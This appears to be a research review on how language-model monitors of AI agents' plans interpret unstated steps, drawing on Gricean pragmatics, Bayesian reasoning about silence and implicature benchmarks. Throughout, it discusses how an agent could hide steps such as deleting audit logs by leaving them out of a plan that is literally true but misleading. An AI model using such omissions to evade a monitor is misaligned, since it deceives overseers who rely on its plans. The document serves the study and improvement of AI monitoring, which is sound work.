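# Pragmatic inference by language models that monitor other models' plans

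## What a plan monitor infers from silence

A plan monitor is a language model that reads another model's plan and decides whether to raise an alarm while someone can still stop the plan from being carried out. This check is useful for AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools and so can do damage. No plan describes everything that will happen, so the monitor also has to interpret the missing steps. Linguists and philosophers have long studied the same problem in human conversation as part of pragmatics, the study of how people convey and understand more than their words literally state.

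An AI agent might write a three-step plan to migrate a company's database from an old server to a new one: export the data, load it onto the new server, and test that the new database works. The plan doesn't mention backing up the data in case it gets corrupted during the move, or deleting the old server's logs, which record who did what on the machine and when. Most readers would probably assume that there will be a backup and that the logs will stay in place, although nothing in the three steps supports either assumption.

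### Two ways to fill a gap

Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, gave the standard account of how readers get from words to unstated conclusions. He observed that talk is usually a joint effort with some shared purpose, and that participants expect each other to contribute what that purpose requires at that moment. He called this expectation the cooperative principle. Under it he placed four groups of maxims: Quality (say what you believe and have evidence for), Relation (be relevant), Manner (be clear, brief and orderly) and Quantity, which matters most for omissions. The first maxim of Quantity is "Make your contribution as informative as is required". The second is not to give more information than that, though Grice was unsure whether it needed to be a separate maxim.

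Grice's best-known example is a letter of reference. A teacher writes about a pupil who has applied for a philosophy job, and says only that his English is excellent and that he has attended tutorials regularly. The reader reasons that the teacher knows the pupil, knows that the reader wants to hear about philosophy, and took the trouble to write. The teacher must therefore think the pupil is no good at philosophy. Grice used the word "implicature" for this kind of conclusion, which a reader draws from the choice of words and which goes beyond what they state.

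Lists regularly produce an implicature called an exhaustivity inference. The reader treats the list as complete and takes whatever is not on it to be false, or not to happen. In an example from *Pragmatic tolerance*, Mary asks Jane whether she danced with John and Bill, and Jane answers "I danced with John". Mary concludes that Jane did not dance with Bill, because a cooperative Jane would have given the more informative answer and named both men if it were true. In the case of the migration, the monitor infers in the same way that the agent will not delete the logs.

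The linguist Stephen Levinson reduced Grice's maxims to three heuristics, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defaults in Semantics and Pragmatics* sets out. The first, "What isn't said, isn't", covers Jane and Bill. The third is that odd wording suggests an odd situation. The second, "What is expressed simply is stereotypically exemplified", covers the backup, because a plain description invites the reader to fill in the normal case. Competent engineers copy a database before they move it, so the reader of a plain migration plan assumes that they will make a copy. This assumption that unmentioned details are as they normally are is called stereotype enrichment. Writers have good reason to rely on it and leave out the obvious. *Hey, guess what* (2026) explains that when a speaker is unexpectedly redundant, listeners wonder why the remark was worth making.

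So the reader concludes that the backup will happen and the log deletion won't, though the plan mentions neither. If the reader swapped the two rules, the same plan would look alarming. An exhaustive reading would mean that there is no backup, and a stereotyped reading would mean that the logs get deleted, if engineers at this company normally wipe them when they retire a server. Nothing in the three steps determines which rule applies to which gap. A reader who assumes that the author is informed, honest and says all that is relevant will choose the rule that favours the author in each case, because those choices make the plan a decent piece of work.

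What a monitor should infer from an omission also depends on the question that the plan answers. *Exhaustivity and anti-exhaustivity in the RSA framework* (Cremers, Wilcox and Spector, 2022) discusses a couple, Mary and Peter, who nearly always go out together. If someone asks whether Mary came to the party, "she did" leaves the listener thinking that Peter probably came too. But if someone asks which of Peter, Mary and Sue came, "Mary did" suggests that Peter stayed at home, even though the two usually go out together. By the same logic, three steps are a full answer to "How will you move the data?", and the plan can leave out the backup without implying that there won't be one. The same three steps would be worrying as an answer to "List every operation that you will run on either server", because they would suggest that no backup is planned.

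### What the author can take back

An author can withdraw an implicature without self-contradiction. In the textbook example, which Gotzner (2026) gives in *Does It Matter What Is Said and Who Said It?*, "Mary ate some of the cookies" suggests that Mary left some, but the speaker can add "In fact, she ate all of them". Grice called this cancellation and noted that context can also cancel an implicature, without an added clause. Allott (2018), in *Conversational implicature*, lists cancelability among the typical properties of implicatures but warns that none of these properties is a fail-safe test. In the migration plan, "these are only the main steps" would cancel the inference about the logs, and "We will skip the backup to save time" would cancel the assumption about the backup.

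This freedom is useful to an author with something to hide because, as Grice pointed out, what a speaker says may be true while what the speaker implicates is false. If a plan lists exporting, loading and testing, an agent that does all three and then deletes the logs has still done everything on the list. Gotzner notes that speakers in a conflict can plausibly deny having meant an implicated meaning if someone challenges it. If the plan instead reads "only these three steps will run", deleting the logs makes that sentence false. Some languages mark this difference in their grammar. In Korean, according to Shin and Trott (2024), in *Do language models capture implied discourse meanings?*, one object marker carries an exhaustivity implicature that the speaker can cancel, and another carries one that the speaker cannot.

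### An author who knows, and who would tell

Mary's conclusion about Bill was reasonable only because Jane both knew whom she had danced with and had no reason to hide it.

Linguists call the first condition the competence assumption. According to *Believing What You're Told*, the speaker must be in a position to know that the stronger statement is false. *Scalar Implicature is Sensitive to Contextual Alternatives* describes an experiment in which Goodman and Stuhlmüller tested this. Laura receives three letters at her company, where letters nearly always contain checks. She looks inside either all three or only two, then reports by phone that some of the letters have checks in them. Participants bet portions of $100 on how many letters contained checks. When Laura had looked at all the letters, they bet much less on three than on two, because "some" suggested "not all". When she had looked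 at only two, the difference disappeared, according to *The Cost of the Epistemic Step*. The same article cites results by Dieuleveut and colleagues that give some support to a rival theory, in which grammar supplies a silent "only", so the role of the speaker's knowledge is still disputed.

An agent could be in Laura's position if it wrote the plan before it looked at the old server, where a clean-up script will delete the logs whether or not the plan lists the deletion. In a similar example from Grice, a man is asked where a friend lives and answers "Somewhere in the South of France". The hearer learns only that the man does not know the town.

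As for willingness, Grice distinguished a speaker who openly opts out ("my lips are sealed") from one who quietly breaks a maxim and so may mislead. Readers seem to adjust for how willing they think a speaker is to be informative. Shortly before the 2024 American election, Gotzner asked 120 Democratic and Republican voters to interpret weak statements that she attributed to Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, for instance whether "likely" meant "likely but not certain". They drew more of these implicatures when the statement was attributed to their own side's candidate. The experiment used adjectives and political loyalty, so we can't infer much from it about the size of any effect with lists, but it suggests that the inference varies with trust.

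When a language model writes the plan, the omission may also not reflect any choice. People who hear "pick up the tall cup" normally take "tall" to mark a contrast with a short cup. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) reports that they withhold this inference when they do not believe the speaker chose the modifier for a reason. If an agent writes three-step migration plans mainly because its training text was full of them, the monitor can infer very little about the logs from the lack of a fourth step.

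### Putting a number on it

One calculation combines all of these considerations. Harris, Corner and Hahn worked it out for letters of reference in *Damned by Faint Praise* (2009) and later gave the argument in a journal article, *James is polite and punctual (and useless)* (2013). In their account, a source can affirm a claim, deny it, or offer nothing. Silence counts against the claim only if silence is less likely when the claim is true than when it is false. A railway timetable is close to the ideal case. It is supposed to list every stop, so if Oxford is not on it, the train does not stop there. Other sources are only partly complete. For example, a search for a lost sock might cover the drawer and the washing machine but not the rest of the house.

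For an unlisted step in a plan, Bayes' theorem gives:

P(step | silence) = P(step) × P(silence | step) ÷ [P(step) × P(silence | step) + P(no step) × P(silence | no step)]

Suppose that, before reading the plan, the monitor assigns a probability of 0.2 to the agent deleting the logs. Suppose also that agents that will leave the logs alone don't mention them, so P(silence | no step) is 1. If the plan doesn't mention deletion, the updated probability depends on how often agents that will delete the logs list that step. If they list it 95% of the time, silence has probability 0.05 given a deletion, and the probability of deletion falls to (0.2 × 0.05) ÷ (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.01 ÷ 0.81, or about 1.2%. If they list it half the time, the probability falls to 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or about 11%. If they never list it, silence is equally likely either way and the probability stays at 20%.

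The table adds the backup, with a prior of 0.9 since most engineers make one. All the inputs are invented for the example.

| How often an author who will take the step lists it | Probability that the agent deletes the logs (prior 20%) | Probability that the agent makes a backup (prior 90%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% of the time | 1.2% | 31% |
| Half the time | 11% | 82% |
| Never | 20% | 90% |

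The exhaustivity inference about the logs corresponds to the top of the middle column, rounded down to "no". Stereotype enrichment of the backup corresponds to the bottom of the right-hand column, rounded up to "yes". Using different rows for the two steps is defensible because honest authors tend to mention unusual steps and leave out routine ones. The weak point is the 95% rate, which has to hold among authors who plan to delete the logs, many of whom may prefer not to say so. If half of them would conceal the deletion and the other half would list it 95% of the time, the overall rate of mention falls to 47.5%. The probability of deletion given silence is then 11.6%, more than nine times the figure for candid authors.

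The bottom row shows the literal reading, in which the monitor accepts only what the text states and leaves everything unlisted open. Cremers and colleagues define a "literal listener" this way. It discards the situations that the message rules out and otherwise keeps its prior beliefs. Reading literally is therefore milder than being suspicious. The monitor isn't reassured by silence, as it would be if it assumed a candid author, but the probability of a deletion stays at its prior value, as does the 90% probability of a backup. Whether a 20% chance of lost logs or a 10% chance of a missing backup deserves an alarm is a separate decision, which depends on how much harm each would cause.

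Silence about the logs raises the probability of a deletion above 20% only if authors who will keep the logs mention them more often than authors who will delete them. A form could create this difference. Suppose every plan has a line for what will happen to the logs, and half of the authors who will keep them fill it in, while those who will delete them leave it blank. A blank line then raises the probability of a deletion from 20% to 33%. A guilty author could lie on the form instead, but a false statement is easier to catch than an omission.

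People's judgements move roughly as the formula predicts. Harris and colleagues had 95 students rate an applicant for a mathematics degree, then told some of them only that he was "punctual, and always did his best to look smart". This praise lowered the ratings when it came from a teacher who had taught him mathematics for the whole course. It had no reliable effect when it came from a tutor who met him once a term, and it raised the ratings when the teacher had first praised his mathematics. The students also estimated how likely the referee was to mention or omit the applicant's ability. Predictions from those estimates correlated with the ratings at 0.43. Harris and colleagues call this correlation strong, but it leaves most of the variation between students unexplained.

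However, an author's habit of mentioning a step may depend on what readers already expect. The Rational Speech Act framework, the family of models that Cremers and colleagues examine, accounts for this. Its speaker weighs how well a message would inform a literal listener against the cost of producing it, and its pragmatic listener infers the situation from the speaker's choice. In the simplest setting, the speaker picks each true message in proportion to the probability that the literal listener would then give to the actual situation, multiplied by e^(−cost). If the bare plan costs 0, adding a step costs 1, and adding an explicit denial ("and no backup") costs 2, then silence lowers the probability for the logs from 20% to about 9%. It raises the probability for the backup from 90% to about 94%, because an author who planned no backup would have had a strong reason to warn the reader.

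Cremers and colleagues call that upward movement anti-exhaustivity, and they did not find it in people. Prior expectations affected which message participants chose, but silence about a likely event did not make them think it more likely. The models that fitted best included a separate mechanism for exhaustive readings. So a monitor should base its confidence in an unmentioned backup on how common backups are, and should not raise it because the plan's author didn't mention one.

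### Which missing steps?

The numbers above cover only steps that someone had already named. The migration plan also doesn't mention emailing the customer table to a competitor, restarting the payroll system, or repainting the server room. Any plan omits indefinitely many things, so an instruction to "flag unlisted steps" has no definite meaning until the monitor has a list of candidate steps to check for.

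Linguists face the same requirement. Shin and Trott define exhaustivity implicatures against a set of alternatives that the context provides. If the guests were to bring a pizza and a cake, "she brought the pizza" implies that she did not bring the cake. Cremers and colleagues note that any workable model contains a finite number of messages. Experiments on partial lists can avoid the problem by asking about particular items, but a monitor in use isn't told which items to consider. Its operator could write a fixed checklist, which would make the results repeatable but miss anything the operator did not think of. Alternatively, the monitor could generate its own list for each plan. This would catch more omissions, but a longer list creates more chances for false alarms, and the items the monitor generates may be the ordinary ones.

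For each candidate, the monitor also needs to indicate whether the concern is that the step will be skipped, as with the backup, or that it will be carried out, as with the logs. A flag that reads only "unlisted step" leaves the person who receives it to work out which concern prompted it.

### Detections and false alarms

Judging whether a change to a monitor has helped requires two rates. The detection rate is the share of faulty plans that the monitor flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound plans that it flags. Neither is enough alone, since a monitor that flags every plan has a detection rate of 100% but also a false alarm rate of 100%.

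Suppose the monitor gives each plan a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and raises an alarm above some threshold. With the threshold at 70, it might flag 60% of the faulty plans and 10% of the sound ones. Those two rates are its operating point. Lowering the threshold to 40 might raise them to 85% and 35%. The monitor would then catch more faulty plans, but it would be no better at telling them from sound ones, because its scores would be the same. If a new prompt or more training instead raised detections to 85% while false alarms stayed at 10%, discrimination would have improved, because the scores of faulty and sound plans would be further apart.

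Instructing a monitor to read a plan literally may make it flag more gaps of every kind, or check only the gaps that matter. A rise in detections doesn't show which happened unless the false alarms are reported too. False alarms matter more when real harm is rarer, because most alarms then come from sound plans.

A direct test would give monitors plans with known omissions, some harmful and some innocent, tell them to read the plans either cooperatively or literally, and measure their error rates on both kinds of omission under each instruction. No published study appears to do all of this. Most of the evidence comes from related tasks. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026), for example, tested agents that received another model's advice while they worked, not monitors judging a plan in advance. Tests of implicature are hard to apply here because they usually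 count the enriched reading as correct, and that reading can be a mistake for a plan monitor.

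## Implicature benchmarks: what models infer beyond the words

An implicature benchmark is a set of short texts with agreed interpretations, which researchers use to measure how often a language model infers what people infer. The correct answer is usually the enriched reading, which adds implicatures and background assumptions to the words, but these benchmarks can still show whether models draw implicatures at all. A model that did not would infer nothing from a migration plan's failure to mention the logs, and it would not need instructions to read literally.

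### Yes, no, and no third answer

*The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022) introduced an early test built from 600 short exchanges. In one, Esther asks Juan whether he can come to her party on Friday, and he answers "I have to work". Each exchange appears twice, once ending "which means no" and once ending "which means yes", and a model is correct if it gives the right ending the higher probability. Guessing would score 50%, and twenty human annotators averaged 86.2%.

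Models trained only to predict text did little better than guessing. GPT-3 scored 57.7% without examples in the prompt. The models that did well had gone through a type of instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as requests, where each training example has its own instruction. OpenAI's text-davinci-001 scored 72.3% and GPT-4 scored 81.8%. Ruis and colleagues could not see how OpenAI had trained its models, so their cleanest comparison is between a 52-billion-parameter Cohere model before and after such tuning. With five solved examples in the prompt, it scored 65.1% before tuning and 75.4% after.

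The Cohere model's results also suggest that a score can understate what a model can infer. The tuned version scored only 60.2% without examples, but 72.8% with a single example. Its performance did not fall when the researchers put random answers in the examples, so the examples probably taught it to reply with yes or no, and nothing about what Juan meant. *PUB* (2024), a later benchmark of several pragmatic tasks, reports that the advantage of instruction tuning shrinks as models get larger, until tuned and untuned models perform about equally well. If that holds generally, tuning may mostly bring out an ability that a large model already has.

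Juan's reply doesn't literally say whether he is coming, but the task has no option for saying so. A model has to infer something, so its accuracy measures only whether it picks the right inference. The task includes both implicatures that depend on their setting and others that hardly do. "Some", in reply to "You know all these people?", implies "not all" in almost any setting. But a reader can recognize "I've gotta get up early" as declining a nightcap only by knowing that drinking late makes it hard to get up early. Both models and people often did worse on examples that need such background knowledge, which an inference about an unmentioned backup also needs.

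### When a literal answer is available

*A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (Hu, Floyd and colleagues, 2022) did give models a literal option. It tested seven models and 374 people on multiple-choice questions about seven phenomena, including irony, metaphor and indirect requests. Most questions offered the intended meaning, a literal reading and a few distractors. The largest models beat chance on almost every task, and their wrong answers were usually the literal reading. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 chose the literal reading more often than people did. A plan monitor with this tendency would make the safer mistake of leaving the question of the logs open.

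Two of the tasks most resemble a misleading plan because the speaker holds something back. In one, Henry switches off the television he has been watching and picks up a textbook. When his mother comes in and asks what he has been doing, he answers "Reading". Among the answer options, the literal one is that he has been reading for some time, and the correct one is that he wants to stay out of trouble. In the other task, Leslie asks Jane about the man she was with last night, and Jane responds by praising the latte. Evasions like Jane's were among the hardest items for the models, along with humour and irony.

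Hu and colleagues then removed the background stories and left only the remark and the question. Accuracy fell most for irony, followed by the deceits and the evasions, and the pattern was similar in models and people. Readers of the full story can tell that Henry is deceiving his mother because it has already mentioned the television. A monitor that sees only the plan lacks this kind of background information, as Henry's mother does.

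### What the reader expected to hear

People draw some implicatures far more readily than others. In one experiment, everyone took "sometimes" to imply "not always", but only 4% took "ugly" to imply "not hideous". *Expectations over Unspoken Alternatives Predict Pragmatic Inferences* (Hu, Levy and colleagues, 2023) tested whether listeners' expectations explain the difference. On this account, a listener rules out the stronger word to the extent that the speaker would have been likely to use it. In terms of the calculation for the logs, an alternative is expected if a speaker who meant it would probably have mentioned it.

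To estimate expectations they used two early language models, BERT and GPT-2. For "The elephant is big", they measured the surprisal of "enormous" in the sentence "The elephant is big, but not enormous". Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a word's probability, so a word that the model expects has a low value. With single words, lower surprisal went with more frequent human inferences in only one of four datasets. GPT-2 gave "huge" a high probability in that slot, for example, when the experiment had asked people about "enormous". So the researchers averaged over a set of alternative words *a*, weighting each by its similarity in meaning to the tested word *s*:

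Pooled surprisal = −log [ Σ P(*a*) × similarity(*s*, *a*) ÷ Σ similarity(*s*, *a*) ]

This measure correlated negatively with how often people drew the inference in three of the four datasets (−0.34 to −0.42). Listeners seem to consider whether the speaker would have expressed the idea in any words. This suggests that a monitor reading a plan should treat "delete the logs" and "clear the audit trail" as one idea when estimating whether an honest author would have mentioned it. However, the experiment used BERT and GPT-2 to predict people's inferences, and did not test whether either model draws the inference itself.

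### Closing a list with a grammatical marker

The Korean object markers from the previous section provide a more direct test of exhaustivity. The marker *lul* lets a speaker cancel the exhaustive reading, but *nun* does not. Shin and Trott wrote 48 short dialogues in six versions each, for 288 stimuli. In one dialogue, Sohee knows that Yuna could have won medals and trophies, and asks what Yuna received. Mina replies that Yuna received a medal, using one of the two markers. She then adds that Yuna also received a trophy, which cancels the exhaustive reading, or that Yuna didn't receive one, which keeps it. In a third continuation, she says that Yuna received only a trophy, which contradicts her reply.

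The researchers measured the surprisal of each continuation (how unexpected the text is to a model) in six models, which ranged from 125 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion. A model that had learned the markers would assign high surprisal to "also received" after *nun* but not after *lul*. Ratings from thirty-four native speakers followed the same pattern. GPT-3 came closest to the speakers' ratings, assigning "also received" higher surprisal than "didn't receive" after *nun* and lower surprisal after *lul*. Three mid-sized Korean models assigned high surprisal to "also received" after either marker, and ChatGPT, which rated the continuations on a seven-point scale, gave it low ratings after both.

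A second experiment casts doubt on the apparent finding that most of the models keep the exhaustive reading even where the speaker may cancel it. Shin and Trott gave the models Mina's intended message, either that Yuna received only the medal or that she received both prizes, and checked which marker they favoured for expressing it. None of the six linked *lul* to the exhaustive message, so the surprise after *lul* probably had another cause, perhaps its usual function of marking the object. ChatGPT often changed its choice when the researchers swapped the order of the options. Otherwise it tended to drop the marker when the message was exhaustive, the opposite of what people did.

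A plan monitor must make the same distinction in English, between a plain list of steps and a promise that only those steps will run. This may be easier for English models, because "only" is an explicit word. Still, of the six models, only GPT-3 treated the contradiction as worse than an awkward continuation. All six are now old, and most are small, so the result is more useful for deciding what to test than for judging current monitors.

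### Measuring a habit of reading

*Experimental Pragmatics with Machines* (Tsvilodub, Marty and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to measuring how readily a model infers more than a sentence literally says when the literal reading would be just as acceptable, which none of the tests so far shows. Its scenarios have three open boxes containing coloured balls and a closed "mystery box" whose contents match those of one of the open boxes. A character who can see inside the open boxes makes a statement, and the model judges it "good" or "bad".

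Suppose every open box contains a yellow ball and the character says, "It is possible that the mystery box contains a yellow ball". Her statement is literally true but weaker than what she knows, which is that the box certainly contains one. A literal reader answers "good". A reader who takes "possible" to imply "not certain", by the same reasoning Mary applies to Bill, answers "bad". Neither answer is correct in this condition, so the share of "bad" answers shows how often the model draws that inference.

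The researchers also tested inferences from "or". "The mystery box contains a yellow ball or a blue ball" is true if there is a yellow ball, but it suggests that a blue one is possible. When none of the open boxes contains a blue ball, people reject such sentences more often than they reject the "possible" sentence. Llama 2 70B and Mixtral-Instruct, two of the five models that did best on the control questions, seemed to make the same distinction, rejecting the misleading "or" sentences but generally accepting the understated "possible" one. So a model can infer more than the literal meaning from one construction and read another literally in the same task. An operator therefore can't use a test with "some" or "possible" to predict how a monitor will treat a list.

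However, some rejections may not reflect implicatures. The researchers compared the models' acceptance rates with people's, including on control sentences that were plainly true or false. GPT-3.5's rates explained 68% of the variation in people's rates overall, and Llama 2's explained 66%. But for sentences of the form "It is possible that the box contains either a yellow ball or a blue ball", Llama 2's rates explained none of the variation, which suggests that it was also misjudging the controls. People responded similarly to sentences with "every" and sentences with "must", while the models' responses varied more. This sensitivity to wording may matter for monitoring plans, which often use "must", "may" and "will".

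### Taking an inference back

*Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models give up an inference when the speaker withdraws it, using 271 implicatures and a cancellation for each. For example, Bo asks Aya whether he can help with anything, and she says she thinks Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks. Bo infers that he could buy them. Aya then cancels the implicature by adding that they must have gotten around to it by now.

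The researchers stated the implied belief and asked each model whether it was true or false, first without the cancellation and then with it. A model recognised the implicature if it favoured "true" before the cancellation. The human figures come from people who rated how likely each belief was.

| Type of item | Number | People who recognised it | Best model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Some" implying "not all" | 46 | 100% | 100% |
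| Implied causes in news articles | 31 | 90% | 94% |
| Constructed two-turn dialogues | 144 | 91% | 81% |
| Real telephone conversations | 50 | 78% | 60% |

In the human column, an implicature counts as recognised if raters put it above their own average. The models were scored by a different standard, so the gaps are approximate. On the real conversations, all the models in the main comparison except Llama 3.3 70B scored below chance, which means they favoured "false" more often than "true". The 81% for constructed dialogues came from GPT-5.4 with its reasoning mode on. Some of those dialogues come from the collection that Ruis and colleagues used, but the 81% isn't comparable with the score they reported because the questions differ.

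Every belief in the recognition test was one that the speaker had implied. A model that answered "true" to everything would score 100%, so the test measures something like a detection rate but not a false alarm rate. As a control, Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues removed the conversation and asked only about the belief. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B still got every "some" item right, and "Not all places do that" is a safe guess about most things. Similarly, a plan monitor that predicts the logs will survive may be relying on what usually happens to logs rather than inferring anything from the plan.

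Models were fairly good at responding to cancellations. On the real conversations, Qwen 3 32B with reasoning lowered its probability for the belief in 84% of cases, compared with 92% for people. But any decrease counted, so a model that went from 95% to 94% would pass while still giving the implicature a high probability. Qwen both recognised the implicature and lowered its probability on only 40% of items, compared with 72% for people. Much of this shortfall must come from implicatures it never recognised. Replacing the hints with explicit denials helped, but usually didn't bring models to 100% except on the "some" items.

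Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues conclude that models are better at keeping beliefs than at changing them. On the real conversations, GPT-5.4 kept its belief after an irrelevant remark 96% of the time, but scored 32% on both cancelling and strengthening remarks. Part of this contrast comes from the scoring. A model was counted as keeping its belief if it stayed on the same side of true and false, but as updating only if its measured probability changed. The researchers estimated GPT-5.4's probabilities from ten sampled answers, so if it said "true" all ten times, the estimate could not rise any further, and a small loss of confidence could go unnoticed.

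In a migration plan, the equivalent of Aya's second remark is "these are only the main steps", which should reopen the question of the logs. A monitor that ignored it would stay more confident than the plan justifies. The results suggest this could happen, especially when an author only hints that a list is incomplete. However, nobody in this experiment had a reason to mislead, and each cancellation came right after the remark it cancelled.

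### Same words, new situation

*DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) keeps a question fixed and changes only the situation around it. "Have you done your homework?" is a rebuke when a father says it sternly to his daughter while she is playing a game. It suggests that the speaker hasn't done her own homework when a panicked student asks her classmates. The model chooses among five interpretations. One is the plain, context-free reading. The others each fit the question in some situation, but only one fits the situation described.

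On 400 hard items, people averaged 88%. OpenAI's o3 did best among twelve models at 67%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 65%. The paper's introduction gives the best score as 76% for GPT-4o, which conflicts with the results table. When models erred, they often read too much into the situation. In one item, an older sibling confidently asks a younger one, who is struggling with groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but a model chose the interpretation "You clearly can't handle that by yourself."

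In 2022, Hu and colleagues found that models erred towards literal readings. Differences between the tests could explain the apparent shift since then towards inferring too much. Arai and Ren offered mostly enriched interpretations, and they picked the hard items partly because models and annotators disagreed on them. Still, the sibling example shows that an enriched reading can be unfriendly. A monitor that makes this kind of error with plans would raise false alarms.

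### Telling a model how to read

Arai and Ren also tried to correct these errors by changing the prompt. One version told models not to commit to an interpretation that was merely compatible with the situation, and another told them not to assume hostility without evidence. A third, drawing on pragmatic theory, guided the model through a cooperative listener's reasoning, from the literal question to the evidence in the situation to the speaker's intent. They then tested all three together.

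Every version of the prompt helped the small models, and the cooperative-listener prompt helped most. With prompting, GPT-5 nano improved from 41% to 73% on the full set of items and GPT-5 mini from 71% to 81%. The larger models barely changed. The score measures agreement with people, so a gain could mean that a model drew more implicatures or fewer unsupported ones. The results show that an instruction about how to read can change what a small model infers, and the gain from the cautious prompt suggests that such an instruction can lead a model to infer less as well as more.

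Ruis and colleagues more clearly encouraged models to infer implied meaning, since the correct answer in their test was always the implicature. When the five examples in the prompt also spelled out the reasoning, GPT-4 rose from 82.0% to 86.5%, level with the human average, while the older text-davinci-001 fell from 74.5% to 67.3%. Neither experiment asked a model to accept only what the text states. The results therefore don't establish that adding this instruction to a large model's prompt would have a strong effect, and an operator who adds it should measure the effect.

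### From dialogues to plans

Most speakers in these benchmarks are cooperative, so a reader is usually right to infer what they leave unsaid. The same habit could make a plan monitor too trusting. A model that readily infers that Juan isn't coming to the party may just as readily infer that an agent that lists three steps will take only those three. A high benchmark score could therefore predict that a model will miss concealed steps when it monitors plans. No one appears to have tested this by giving the same models both an implicature benchmark and a set of plans with known omissions.

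The prediction could also fail because a model that can draw an inference may not draw it unprompted. Most of these tests give the model the inference to judge or to choose from a set of options, whereas a plan monitor has to think of the logs itself. A monitor that never thinks of them hasn't inferred that they are safe, though the effect is the same if it raises no alarm. A monitor might also be able to draw the inference but refrain because it was instructed to. The Cohere model's jump after one example shows how much a change in the prompt can alter the answers without teaching the model anything about implicature.

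A test of the tendency to infer more than the text says would have to let the model answer that something can't be determined from the text. It would also need items where that answer is correct, so that a model that always infers more loses marks. Short dialogues seldom provide such items, because someone who replies "I have to work" to an invitation expects the listener to infer a refusal. Incomplete lists provide them easily, because the experimenter knows what the list leaves out and can choose whether to tell the model that the list is complete.

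## A partial list read as a complete one

*When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on incomplete lists of this kind. In one item from its benchmark, CROWN-QA, the model must say whether a fictional conference, MLConf 2025, published a paper with "structured prompt plans" in its title. The model sees three titles, none of which contains the phrase. In one version the titles come from "the master index", so the correct answer is no. In the other they come from "the highlights digest", which may leave papers out, so the correct answer is "unknown".

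The question and the three titles are identical in both versions, so a model that always gives the same answer gets one version of every pair wrong. Min and colleagues call it over-closure when a model answers "no" although the evidence does not cover the question, and under-closure when it answers "unknown" although the evidence is complete. A plan monitor over-closes if it takes a summary of the migration's main steps as proof that the agent won't delete the logs. It under-closes if it has a complete list of the agent's commands, with no deletion among them, and still answers "unknown".

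### When a list supports a "no"

Database designers face the same choice. Under the closed-world assumption, anything missing from a database is false, while under the open-world assumption it is unknown. According to *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023), most web-scale knowledge bases use the open-world assumption, and a compromise is to treat some parts of the data as closed and the rest as open. A reader who draws an exhaustivity inference makes the closed-world assumption about a text, while a literal reader makes the open-world assumption unless the text claims to be complete.

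CROWN-QA's rule for answering "no" compares two scopes. S(q) is everything that the question asks about, and S(E) is everything that the evidence sets out to describe. A "no" is correct only if

the evidence covers all of S(E), and S(q) ⊆ S(E),

where ⊆ means that the question's scope lies entirely inside the evidence's scope. Suppose the question concerns papers in every track of a conference, and the list is a complete index of the main track. Nothing is missing from the list, but the paper could be in another track, so the answer is "unknown". Min and colleagues call this a scope mismatch. In the same way, a complete list of operations on the new server doesn't settle what will happen to the logs on the old one.

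This rule is stricter than the probability calculation for unlisted steps, where silence can make a deletion less likely without ruling it out. *The epistemology of absence based inference* also sets a lower bar, treating an inference from silence as reliable if the reader's source would have reported a high proportion of the relevant facts. A highlights digest might well mention only a third of the papers, so its silence about a paper is weak evidence that the paper doesn't exist, and CROWN-QA's correct answer is still "unknown".

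### Four ways to signal completeness

The controlled part of the benchmark has 2,500 pairs, drawn from student records, grant rules, medical contraindications, legal rules and conference proceedings. Half of the pairs contrast a complete list with a partial one, and the other half contrast a complete list with a scope mismatch.

The texts treat coverage in four ways. Some state it outright ("this is the complete list") and some paraphrase it ("the official registry of all" items of some kind). Some only imply it through the type of source, which may be complete, like the master index, or partial, like the highlights digest, an "activity feed", an "update bulletin" or a "briefing summary". The rest contain a decoy, a prominent mention of a complete source that doesn't establish that the list shown covers the question.

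Min and colleagues tested three small models, Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. In the baseline prompt, they asked whether the absence "licenses a negative answer" but did not explain when it does. Over-closure was 37.2% for Qwen, 40.8% for Haiku and 76.0% for Gemma. All three over-closed more often than they under-closed.

The baseline probably overstates how badly the models read, because they had to guess what the two labels meant. When the texts stated their coverage outright, Haiku answered both versions of a complete–partial pair correctly 38.0% of the time, and 97.8% of the time once the prompt explained the rule.

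The rule barely improved accuracy on implied coverage, where Haiku went from 9.3% to 10.6%. In this group, across the four main prompts, the three models correctly answered "no" for 82.4–100% of the complete lists but "unknown" for only 0–27.9% of the partial ones. The score for each type of partial source stayed below 32%, so no single odd phrase was responsible. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues found a similar contrast with cancellations, which models handled better when the speaker explicitly denied the implicature.

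Min and colleagues report no human scores, so it isn't clear how many people would treat an "update bulletin" as partial. They used rules to set the correct answers when they built the items, and they inspected a sample by hand. A reasonable person might also give some of the models' wrong answers.

### What each prompt changed

The table gives over-closure first and under-closure second, both in per cent. These rates cover all the pairs, including the scope mismatches.

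| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 37.2 / 21.6 | 40.8 / 11.8 | 76.0 / 0.9 |
| Stated rule | 26.9 / 13.2 | 13.3 / 19.6 | 44.6 / 5.4 |
| Rule and step-by-step reasoning | 27.9 / 4.4 | 12.4 / 7.8 | 24.8 / 4.9 |
| Rule and default to "unknown" | 13.0 / 30.6 | 12.1 / 21.7 | 31.0 / 6.8 |
| Rule and self-check | 8.8 / 42.3 | 16.6 / 13.1 | 51.8 / 2.0 |
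| Certificate | 20.4 / 14.0 | 13.3 / 11.0 | 55.6 / 1.9 |
| Certificate and reasoning | 24.6 / 4.0 | 17.6 / 6.6 | 40.3 / 1.6 |

Stating the rule reduced over-closure in all three models. Qwen also under-closed less, so it had become better at telling complete lists from other lists, but Haiku and Gemma gave fewer correct "no" answers than before.

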